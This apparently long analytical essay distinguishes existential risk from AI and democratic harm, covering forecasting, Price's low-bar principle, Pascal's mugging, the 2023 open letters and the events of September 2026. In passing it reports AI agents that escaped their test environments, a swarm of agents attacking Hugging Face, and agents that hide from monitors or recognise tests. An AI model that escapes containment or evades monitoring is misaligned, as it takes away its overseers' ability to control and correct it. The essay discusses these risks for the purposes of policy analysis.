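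They also argue that no one can tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. The first rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to report the higher end of their range.

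Extinction estimates could therefore be far too high without anyone finding out, but that doesn't mean they are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 shorter-term forecasts from the 2022 tournament that produced some of the best-known estimates. Specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated it the most, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that anyone who trusted the extinction estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters' lower ones. The errors about AI progress weaken that advice, although someone can misjudge the speed of progress and still be right about extinction.

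### Big bang, low bar

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors examine many patients who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing one could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. Price concludes that people who dismiss existential risk from AI should carry the heavier burden of proof, a point he directs at a 2023 editorial in *Nature*.

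His main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that freezing weather made a launch too dangerous. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers at the agency put the risk at about one in 100.

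For AI, Price suggests a much stricter limit, borrowed from commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. He offers the figure only as a crude upper bound, and it is hard to apply because AI development isn't divided into units like flights. A limit of one in 10 million per model released would be very different from one in 10 million per century.

The principle does not need that figure. It follows from a standard rule for decisions under risk:

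act when p × L > C

Here p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss if it happens, and C is the cost of acting. With a 1% chance of losing all eight billion people alive, the expected loss is:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 lives

The figure of 80 million deaths is an average over a hundred imagined futures. Nobody dies in 99 of them and everybody dies in the other, so none of them has 80 million deaths.

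Dividing both sides of the rule by L gives the lowest probability that justifies acting, C ÷ L. Suppose slowing AI would delay medical advances that would have saved a million lives (an invented figure). With L at 8 billion lives, the threshold is 1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or one in 8,000. The threshold falls as the possible loss grows, which is Price's principle.

This version of the rule assumes that acting removes the whole risk. A policy that reduced the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save an expected 8 million lives, not 80 million. The more accurate rule multiplies the loss by the reduction in probability:

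act when (p before − p after) × L > C

### When the probability is a guess

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. With eight billion lives at stake, the expected loss is 8 million lives on the first estimate and 2 billion on the second.

| Probability | Expected loss of life |
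|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 |
| 0.1% (sceptical group) | 8 million |
| 0.35% (99% weight on the sceptics, 1% on the concerned) | 28 million |
| 1% | 80 million |
| 25% (concerned group) | 2 billion |

The middle row shows how a small doubt changes the answer. Someone who is 99% sure that the sceptics' figure is right, and gives the other figure the remaining 1%, should use a probability of about 0.35%:

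0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0035

That more than triples the sceptics' expected loss. In calculations like this, the highest estimate a person won't rule out largely determines the result, even if it has the least support.

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. He imagines someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, the share among the sides seen. But only one side is known to have a star, so the evidence supports a "belief" of 1/6. Only two sides are known to be blank, so up to four could have stars, which makes the "plausibility" of a star 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility comes from the three unseen sides.

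An expert who gives a 25% chance of extinction might have complete evidence, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe and the rest against, or very little evidence, with 0.1% pointing to catastrophe, 0.3% against and 99.6% unknown. The probability is the same because the ratio is one to three in both cases. In the second case, however, the expected number of deaths in a population of eight billion is 8 million if a government uses belief (the 0.1% pointing to catastrophe), 2 billion if it uses probability (25%) and almost 8 billion if it uses plausibility (the 99.7% that doesn't point against catastrophe). The government can't use the expected-loss rule to choose among these figures.

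Lohn acknowledges that these measures are also attempts to quantify the unknowable. They are more useful for finding out what people disagree about. He shows that one person could estimate the risk at 0.1% and another at 25% even if both have the same 0.05% belief in catastrophe and differ only over how much evidence there is against it. Evidence about how well people can keep control of AI might settle that disagreement, but more warnings about what AI might do would not.

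### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough loss can justify acting on any probability, however small, people can exploit that rule by inventing enormous losses. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will do it. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected reward is 100 days and the wallet is worth only one day to him. If Pascal had been more doubtful, the mugger could have offered more.

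Richards and colleagues make a similar objection to treating extinction from AI as a global priority. They compare it to Pascal's original wager, in which any nonzero chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. They argue that anyone who really accepted this reasoning would want to stop all AI research now and might even support bombing data centres.

Price replies that the objection does not apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. Some of these estimates have risen since he wrote. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10% (Franzen 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*).

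Even if the estimates were much lower, people would ordinarily guard against risks of that size. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, suggests that worries about Pascal's mugging don't apply to risks of one in a million or more. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet airliners have at least two engines and pilots rehearse losing one. Astronomers watch for asteroids that could destroy civilization, although Lewis puts the chance of such an impact at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century.

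*Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Price's kind of reply uses the wrong probability. Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the result in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the offer is still a mugging because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. The relevant probability is the chance that acting makes a difference, which is the drop in probability in the more accurate version of the rule.

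This is a serious gap in Price's reply, though it matters more for an individual choosing a career or a donation than for a government. A government that can regulate the companies building the most advanced systems has a much better chance of changing the outcome than an individual does, but it still needs a reason to think that a particular law would reduce the risk rather than increase it. Hiller and Hasan argue in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* that a person can discount a tiny chance of a great reward if there are many symmetric possibilities, such as another stranger who would reward Pascal for refusing. AI is different to the extent that evidence favours one possibility over its opposite. The agents that escaped their test environments in 2026 provide some evidence of this kind.

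The size of the loss, L, also needs a limit. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger uses research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential to make the offer tempting. If L counts only the eight billion people alive today, a one-in-a-million risk of losing them all means 8,000 expected deaths, which could justify a safety programme but not reorganising society. If L also includes everyone who might ever live, it could be so large that hardly any probability would be small enough to ignore. Price's principle is therefore easier to defend when it counts only people already alive.

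### Whether a guess can justify a policy

Price's answer to the mugging objection relies on the same estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". If Hubinger's 10% is only a feeling, it cannot show that the risk is too large for the objection to apply.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts as research but object to using them in public policy, because they think a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons that do not depend on a controversial belief. Even a 1% chance of billions of deaths, taken literally, would push governments to increase safety spending by orders of magnitude and to consider stopping AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be very unwise to base such large decisions on estimates made without any method.

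Price accepts that the probabilities are rough, but says the difference between AI and *Challenger* is one of degree. He argues that the engineers had no large trials either, and that risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed figures. He is also right that doing nothing is a choice, because a government that ignores the risk is betting that it is low. But the *Challenger* engineers had designed the system they were worried about, as Price acknowledges. They could name the part that would fail and the weather that would cause it, and they were asking only for a delay. Banning or licensing advanced AI would cost far more than a delayed launch, and the evidence for doing so is weaker.

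Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk reliably, as they argue, their expectation that it would increase needs justification too.

Kapoor and Narayanan have a stronger case about the harm precaution can do. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and occasional military confrontation it took to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Even that effort depended on enriched uranium being hard to obtain. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, so Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions to delay its spread by only a few months unless governments keep making them stricter. They also recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened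 a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

Precautions against existential risk from AI can worsen its harms to democracy, and vice versa. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that confining powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but would concentrate power that people could use to undermine democracy. Making models freely available would spread that power, but could release a system that nobody could control.

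Price says little about these costs, because his principle sets a bar for taking a risk seriously, not for choosing a response. The threshold C ÷ L shows why the two differ. Whistleblower protection or an early-warning system costs little, so even a very small probability justifies it if it would reduce the risk at all. A ban needs a much higher probability and good evidence that it would work. Narayanan and Kapoor also support the cheaper measures, which they expect to help whatever happens with AI. They place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom, while Price places it on people who want to dismiss the danger. A government can accept both demands by requiring more than a guess before it either bans AI or ignores the risk.

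### The same scrutiny for democratic harm

Warnings about democracy were also guesses made before the evidence, but people could soon check them against events. The "first AI election" that many Americans expected in 2024 did not happen. The warnings may still have been reasonable under Price's principle, provided that the precautions they called for imposed little burden.

A failure to find an effect is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose researchers randomly show AI-made content to half the people in a study, and voters are otherwise evenly divided between two candidates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in vote share of size d, at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, they need about this many people in each half:

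n ≈ 3.92 ÷ d²

For a change of one percentage point, d is 0.01 and n is about 39,000. For a tenth of a point, n is 3.9 million. The eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion compared groups of fewer than 1,500 people, far too few to detect a one-point shift reliably.

No study can rule out an effect too small to detect, so people could keep asserting it after every election in which no harm was found. To make the concern testable, they would have to say how large an effect they fear and in what kind of race.

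Slow loss of trust is even harder to study. Elections recur, but nobody can rerun a country's history without AI to see how public trust would have changed. Trust could also fall a little each year without any single election revealing the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* lists the erosion of social trust and democratic backsliding among the risks that would matter more than catastrophe if AI develops as they expect. They support this with historical precedent, such as the upheaval of the Industrial Revolution, rather than measurements of AI's effect on trust. That is a much looser standard than the one they apply to extinction forecasts. However, researchers can at least study trust across countries and over time, and people could still act after a decline became clear.

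### What would raise or lower each concern

Researchers can test some steps of the argument about existential risk, but not its conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues are testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research, where success can't be checked automatically. Expert reviewers rejected the papers by leading agents. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models to get early warning that AI could automate AI research. The checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe, such as fully automated production, could serve as later warnings.

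| Issue | Would raise the concern | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk: AI that speeds up its own development | Expert reviewers start to accept agents' open-ended research | Agents keep failing as models and tools improve |
| Existential risk: failure of oversight | Agents run unnoticed for weeks, or return after staff remove them | Monitors catch agents trained to hide, over several generations of models |
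| Existential risk: no recovery | Machines run mines, power stations and chip factories without people | Operators show in realistic drills that they can shut down widely used systems |
| Democratic harm: votes | Large studies find shifts bigger than the margins of close races | Studies of heavily targeted close races rule out shifts of that size |
| Democratic harm: trust | Trust falls more among people who see more AI fakes, after researchers allow for other causes | Repeated surveys over several elections find no such difference |

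When researchers test AI agents for existential risk, a bad result is more informative than a good one, because an agent that evades its monitors proves that evasion is possible, while one that behaves well may have recognised the test. In studies of elections, voters have no comparable reason to hide any effect AI has on them, and researchers can look for that effect again in each new campaign.

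## How public debate came to merge the two

Politicians, journalists and campaigners often treat the two concerns as one subject called "AI risk", although they need different evidence. Part of the confusion comes from wording that makes a threat to democracy sound like a threat to human survival. People also confuse the evidence, for instance when they take a fake video as a sign of coming catastrophe. They confuse the remedies when they offer one measure as an answer to both dangers.

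### Words, evidence and remedies

On 1 November 2023, while governments were meeting for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the American vice-president Kamala Harris said in a speech in London that people call some dangers of AI existential because they could end humanity. She then described people who could no longer tell fact from fiction because of a flood of AI-made falsehoods, and asked whether that was "not existential for democracy".

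Harris kept the two meanings apart and used the word "existential" to argue that present harms deserve attention too. Shortening the point to "AI is an existential threat" loses the distinction because it leaves out what would stop existing. By Bostrom's definition, a country's loss of democracy is not existential if people can later regain it.

Evidence for the two concerns gets mixed up when people put alarming findings side by side. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes the opening of an article by the journalist Toluse Olorunnipa, which describes AI agents that escaped their test environments that summer and then election researchers who got chatbots to produce realistic pictures of ballot fraud. A reader could easily take these as two signs of the same danger, though Olorunnipa does not claim that either finding supports the other. The agents got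 past their operators' barriers, whereas the chatbots gave users the pictures they had asked for. Convincing fakes are good evidence that safeguards against misuse are weak, but almost no evidence about whether people could shut down a system that resisted them.

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, people can be too quick to dismiss other risks. *The Democrats Push AI Panic Ahead of the Midterms* (Stone, 2026) likened that year's alarm about AI to the fear that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium, which came to nothing. People could reason the same way from the 2026 midterms, since AI-made advertisements had no visible effect on the results. But that outcome doesn't show whether companies can control their AI agents.

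The clearest example of confused remedies is an open letter from March 2023, which asked companies to stop training their most powerful AI systems for at least six months, citing both propaganda and the loss of control of civilisation. A pause would have delayed more capable systems, so it had some bearing on loss of control. But it would have done little about propaganda, because the chatbots and image generators already on sale were good enough for most fakes and would have remained available. Conversely, a law that makes campaigns label AI-made advertisements might help voters, but it would not keep an AI agent inside its test environment.

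### The two open letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter four months after the release of ChatGPT. The signatories included Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. One paragraph of the letter lists four questions: whether humanity should let machines flood its information channels with "propaganda and untruth", automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace humans, and risk losing control of civilisation.

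The letter doesn't explain how these dangers are related. A reader could take them as four separate problems, or as stages of one process that begins with propaganda and ends with the loss of civilisation. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

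| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 |
| Dangers named | Propaganda, the loss of all jobs, nonhuman minds that replace people, loss of control of civilisation | Extinction |
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, then regulate | Treat the risk as a global priority |
| Democracy | Expects AI to cause political disruption, "especially to democracy" | Not mentioned |

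The Center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks amid a much broader discussion of AI, and that a short statement might help. Its brevity also made it easy to sign. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed, although the pause letter had asked their companies to stop work. Signatories did not have to support a particular law or agree on how AI would cause extinction. One might have been thinking of runaway AI and another of terrorists using a chatbot to design a virus.

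The statement separates the two concerns more clearly than the pause letter does, because it doesn't mention democracy. But newspapers covered both documents within ten weeks, some of the same people signed both, and neither describes a chain of causes. Anyone who followed the news that spring could reasonably have taken the two documents for a single warning from the same group of experts.

### Speakers and surveys that cover both

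Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the methods behind modern AI, left Google in the same spring to speak freely. He told *The New York Times* that his immediate worry was that false photos, videos and text would fill the internet until the average person could no longer tell what was true. He also feared that later systems would threaten humanity. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball recounts Hinton's appearance on the BBC programme *Newsnight* in September 2026. Hinton called a chance of human extinction above 10% within a decade "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

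Hinton sees AI-generated fakes as a present danger and human extinction as a later one, and he has never claimed that the first leads to the second. But the audience hears about both from the same famous scientist, whose expertise does not apply equally to each. Knowing how neural networks learn helps somewhat in judging whether people could control a very capable one, but much less in judging how voters respond to a fake video.

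Harari goes further and combines both worries in one argument. In an essay for *The Economist* in April 2023, he wrote that people had long feared machines that would kill or enslave them by physical means, but that new AI tools threatened the survival of civilisation "from an unexpected direction", through language. He argued that laws, money and religions all depend on stories people tell each other, and democracy depends on conversation, so an AI that mastered language could take over a culture without any robots. The first remedy he suggested was modest by comparison, a rule that an AI must disclose that it is an AI. Harari makes a real causal claim, but it depends on AI being far more persuasive than any experiment has found it to be.

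Company leaders also put many dangers on one list. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 38-page essay on the risks of powerful AI. Quartz called it a "civilizational-risk map" that covered bioterrorism, autocracy, upheaval at work and the concentration of wealth.

Surveys reinforce the habit by asking about different dangers on one scale. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, whose median estimate for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%. The survey also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A journalist can truthfully report both figures in one sentence about worried scientists, but they can't be used to compare the dangers, because the 5% is an estimate of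 probability and the 86% is the share of people who think a problem deserves concern.

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts to rate the severity of a range of risks. They ranked misinformation and disinformation second over the next two years. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 30th over two years but fifth over ten, the largest rise on the list. The misinformation category includes falsehoods that people write without AI, and the AI category covers every kind of bad result, including job losses and loss of control over AI. Headlines can easily misrepresent the two rankings as a democratic risk now and an existential risk later.

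### September 2026

The existential-risk concern became an election issue in the United States within about a week. On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, according to AFP's *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026).

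Evan Hubinger, who gave the estimate above 10% that Hinton endorsed, supported Coxon in public. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making an AI system more capable than people obey its creators, but that the risk from current models was "low". In the later argument, people tended to leave out both points.

On Saturday Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI soon agreed and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed a slower pace, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026).

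Amodei's most specific warning was about a cyberattack, not extinction or elections. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He expected worse later if AI became more powerful without safeguards. The public also had other dangers in mind that week. Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, notes that a few days earlier Anthropic had revealed that people had used Claude in attempts to make biological weapons, spy on Ukraine and cheat users of dating apps.

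Barack Obama had meanwhile told Democrats to campaign on AI. Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026) reported his warning that AI could be "dangerous" if people managed it badly. His proposals were more ordinary than their timing made them seem. In remarks quoted in Associated Press' *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026), he suggested that the party present plans for safety and for protecting children, and say concretely which jobs AI would displace.

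President Donald Trump responded to all of it at once. On Sunday he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising things that he said would not happen. On Monday he posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax, and alleged a conspiracy against both AI and data centres, as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported. According to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped the warnings with climate change, his impeachments and the investigation of his links with Russia.

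| Who | Danger they had in mind | Which concern it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Self-improving superintelligence kills everyone | Existential risk |
| Amodei | Agents take over the internet, with growing damage | A severe loss of control that people might still reverse; existential only if it kept growing |
| Obama | Unsafe AI, harm to children, lost jobs | Mostly neither |
| Voters near new data centres | Lost farmland, scarce water, higher electricity bills | Neither |
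| Trump | Everything above, as parts of one hoax | Both, and much else |

Some of the president's supporters suggested that the alarm about AI was timed to the midterm elections. In a *New York Post* column, *Obama and the Dems are suspiciously sounding the 'AI apocalypse' alarm*, Divine (2026) called it convenient that the scare had peaked as the midterm season began. Stone suggested that Democrats hoped fear of AI would bring young people out to vote. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, and his podcast co-hosts suggested a coordinated "psyop" (an operation to manipulate public opinion) tied to the election and to competition from freely available AI models.

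Politicians look for issues in September of an election year, so the timing explains their interest, but it is poor evidence about the danger itself. No one has shown that Obama arranged Coxon's resignation or the summer's attack on Hugging Face, and Altman and Musk do not appear to be acting for the Democratic Party. Stone's account also shows how a warning becomes more certain as people repeat it. She quoted Coxon as having written that AI "will kill all humanity over the next few years", but Coxon had written "could" and had attributed the belief to the people who build AI.

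### What "AI and the election" came to mean

By October the phrase "AI and the election" had several meanings. It could mean fake videos and false chatbot answers, which are harms to the election, or arguments over data centres, jobs and regulation, which are issues in the election, as taxes are. It could also mean the AI industry's campaign money. Bode and Groome add a more hopeful meaning, that election officials may use AI to run elections more efficiently if they can get the money and expertise.

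Most of the money went through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, drew much of its funding from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. About 42% of that, $21.3 million, went on campaigning for and against one candidate, Alex Bores.

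Bores had written an AI regulation bill in New York's state legislature that dealt with severe harm from the most advanced models. He lost his primary for Congress in June, and said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". His race shows how closely the meanings can overlap. The industry spent heavily on a local election because of a law about catastrophic risk, which made the race a story about AI and democracy even without a deepfake.

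*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the networks became more careful as opposition to AI grew in both parties. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

The industry's candidates did badly where the result was in doubt. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side crypto and AI super PACs supported lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after election day. Those groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. White's later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, points out that they could still boast of many victories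 because they had also backed candidates in safe seats. The AI groups' biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

That reading overstates the evidence. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, but Republicans lost heavily in general, and White's totals include crypto companies' money. The results do not show how many people voted because of AI, let alone because they feared it could cause extinction.

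Campaign money from the AI industry also differs from the democratic harms that researchers measure, such as a chatbot giving a false polling date. The chatbot's output damages the election directly, whereas a super PAC funded by an AI investor uses the same methods as one funded by an oil company. Such spending may well be bad for democracy, but AI's capabilities are not the cause. Some commentators instead connect the money to extinction. Carpenter (2026), in *‘In the interest of abundant neglect’*, argues that politicians will not act on that danger because they take the industry's donations. By that account, a weakness of democracy that predates AI makes existential risk from AI harder to prevent.

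### Studies of news coverage

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz examined 30 years of articles in *The New York Times*. Discussion of AI rose sharply after 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Worries about ethics, jobs and losing control of AI became more common in the later years.

*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, sampled 760 articles from six British news outlets over eight months. Nearly 60% were about the industry's products, announcements and initiatives, and a third of the people quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

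In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund analysed 5,846 English-language articles from the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. Coverage of AI rose tenfold after the release, and reporters gave more space to experts and political leaders and linked AI more closely with danger. The period ends in May 2023, so it includes the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and Harari's essay.

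These studies support the view that companies and prominent individuals strongly influence what the public reads about AI. They do not measure how often a single article mixes existential risk with harm to democracy, which is needed to test whether public debate merges the two. A researcher could measure this fairly easily by taking articles from September and October 2026, recording the danger each one names and the evidence it offers, and counting how often the danger belongs to one concern and the evidence to the other.

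Interviews with 25 scholars in 2020 may help explain why election harms get absorbed into larger stories. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, asked them which stories about AI dominated. The negative ones were either "existentially spectacular", with a superintelligence that takes over, or "individually threatening", with AI as a risk to a person's livelihood and safety. Damage to elections fits neither type well, since it harms a whole society without killing anyone or taking a particular person's job. A journalist who wants to make it vivid may borrow from the spectacular story. But the scholars were describing their impressions, and Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the stories themselves.

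### The charge of hype

Many warnings about extinction and about democracy share the premise that AI is, or soon will be, extraordinarily powerful. Critics call this hype and note that it suits the companies selling AI, because saying a product is powerful enough to end the world can make it more attractive to investors.

The argument came up as soon as the pause letter appeared. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential paper on the dangers of large language models, supported some of the letter's requests, including watermarks for AI-made media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed them. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that even the letter's worry about propaganda was speculative, and that people trusting inaccurate tools was a more real danger.

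In autumn 2026 the critics had a much larger audience. Ball argues that the AI industry, helped by a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines, has imposed the story of extinction on the public, and that interviewers rarely ask what qualifies AI researchers to predict humanity's fate. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) observes that the same people are likely to profit from investment in both AI and AI safety. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya saw a more direct motive in Amodei's essay, which he read as a case for stopping freely available models and concentrating power in Anthropic.

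Ball's point about expertise is fair, but his claim about where the story came from is weaker. The industry has spread the idea and profited from it, but did not invent it. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, decades before any of these companies existed.

The financial motive is also complicated. AI shares fell during the September alarm, and Trump asked when business leaders had ever demanded regulation that would bankrupt them. But a brief fall in share prices does not rule out a long-term advantage, and strict rules could hurt small competitors more than Anthropic. Coxon's case is harder to explain as salesmanship, because he gave up his job in the industry. A speaker's motive does not determine whether a claim is true, but it is a good reason to look for independent evidence, such as METR's findings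 about agents or university experiments on persuasion.

The charge also applies more strongly to existential risk, which requires a system that is dangerously good at something. AI can harm democracy without being that capable, and sometimes does so because it is unreliable, as when a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for registering to vote. A crude fake can frighten an election official even if AGI never arrives. If companies turned out to have greatly exaggerated AI's abilities, Harari's argument would lose most of its force, but these harms to democracy would remain.

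### The case for joining the issues

Some people join the two concerns deliberately, and they have good reasons. In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas propose that people who worry about near-term dangers and people who worry about long-term ones make an "incompletely theorized agreement", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, someone who fears runaway AI and someone who fears secret political bias in chatbots can both support independent inspections without having to persuade each other.

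American politics in 2026 provided some basis for such a coalition. Carpenter quotes *The New York Times* calling anxiety about AI a rare issue on which many Republican and Democratic voters agree. Stone mentions that Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, was joining the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders to protest about AI and jobs. A campaign only about extinction or only about deepfakes might not have brought the two men together.

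The two concerns also share some causes. A company that fears its rivals has less time to test whether its agents obey limits and whether its chatbot answers questions about voting correctly. Most outsiders have to rely on what companies choose to reveal about either problem. Amodei's promise to give external evaluators the same access as employees could therefore help with both, if the evaluators look for both. A regulator would also need many of the same powers to address either one, such as demanding records, questioning staff and requiring companies to report incidents.

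Even when the same powers serve both concerns, each still needs its own work. An inspector can confirm that an agent cannot escape its test environment without learning anything about how a chatbot describes a political candidate, and a shared budget may go mainly to whichever danger is in the news. A coalition built on both concerns can also split over details, such as whether to restrict freely available models.

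Joining the issues also carries a political risk, as Trump's post showed. He could dismiss "all other things bad" along with the robots, without having to dispute the evidence on fake videos or chatbot errors. A bill that combined labels for political advertisements with limits on training new models would face a similar problem, since an opponent of either part would have a reason to vote against the whole bill.

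## Whether talk of extinction distracts from democratic harms

Some critics object to talk of extinction because they think it draws attention away from the harm AI already does, a claim researchers call the distraction hypothesis. The claim is about the effects of such talk, so whether it is true doesn't depend on whether existential risk is real. In the best experiments so far, reading about extinction did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms. Researchers know much less about how such talk affects news editors, funders and governments.

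### The case for distraction

The argument that talk of extinction distracts from democratic harms begins with the point, made by Richards and colleagues, that institutions, like people, have finite attention, and that people take cues from each other about what deserves it. A threat to the whole species is more dramatic than AI giving voters the wrong polling date, so it will often get more attention. Technology companies may welcome this, because rules for a future superintelligence cost them little now, while rules on deepfakes or false answers would affect products they already sell. Legislators could then spend years on hypothetical machines and leave voters unprotected from current ones.

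Critics made this argument within days of the pause letter in March 2023. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, called it dangerous "to distract ourselves" with an imagined utopia or apocalypse. They listed harms the letter did not address, including worker exploitation, concentration of power and an explosion of synthetic media that "endangers our information ecosystem".

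That June, an editorial in the journal *Nature* argued that talk of AI destroying humanity suits technology companies and hinders regulation. Its headline, which Price and Connelly (2023) quote in *Nature and the Machines*, was "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in *Scientific American* in August, accused company laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". As an example of the result, Hanna and Bender cited the voluntary promises AI companies made to President Biden that summer, which they considered toothless.

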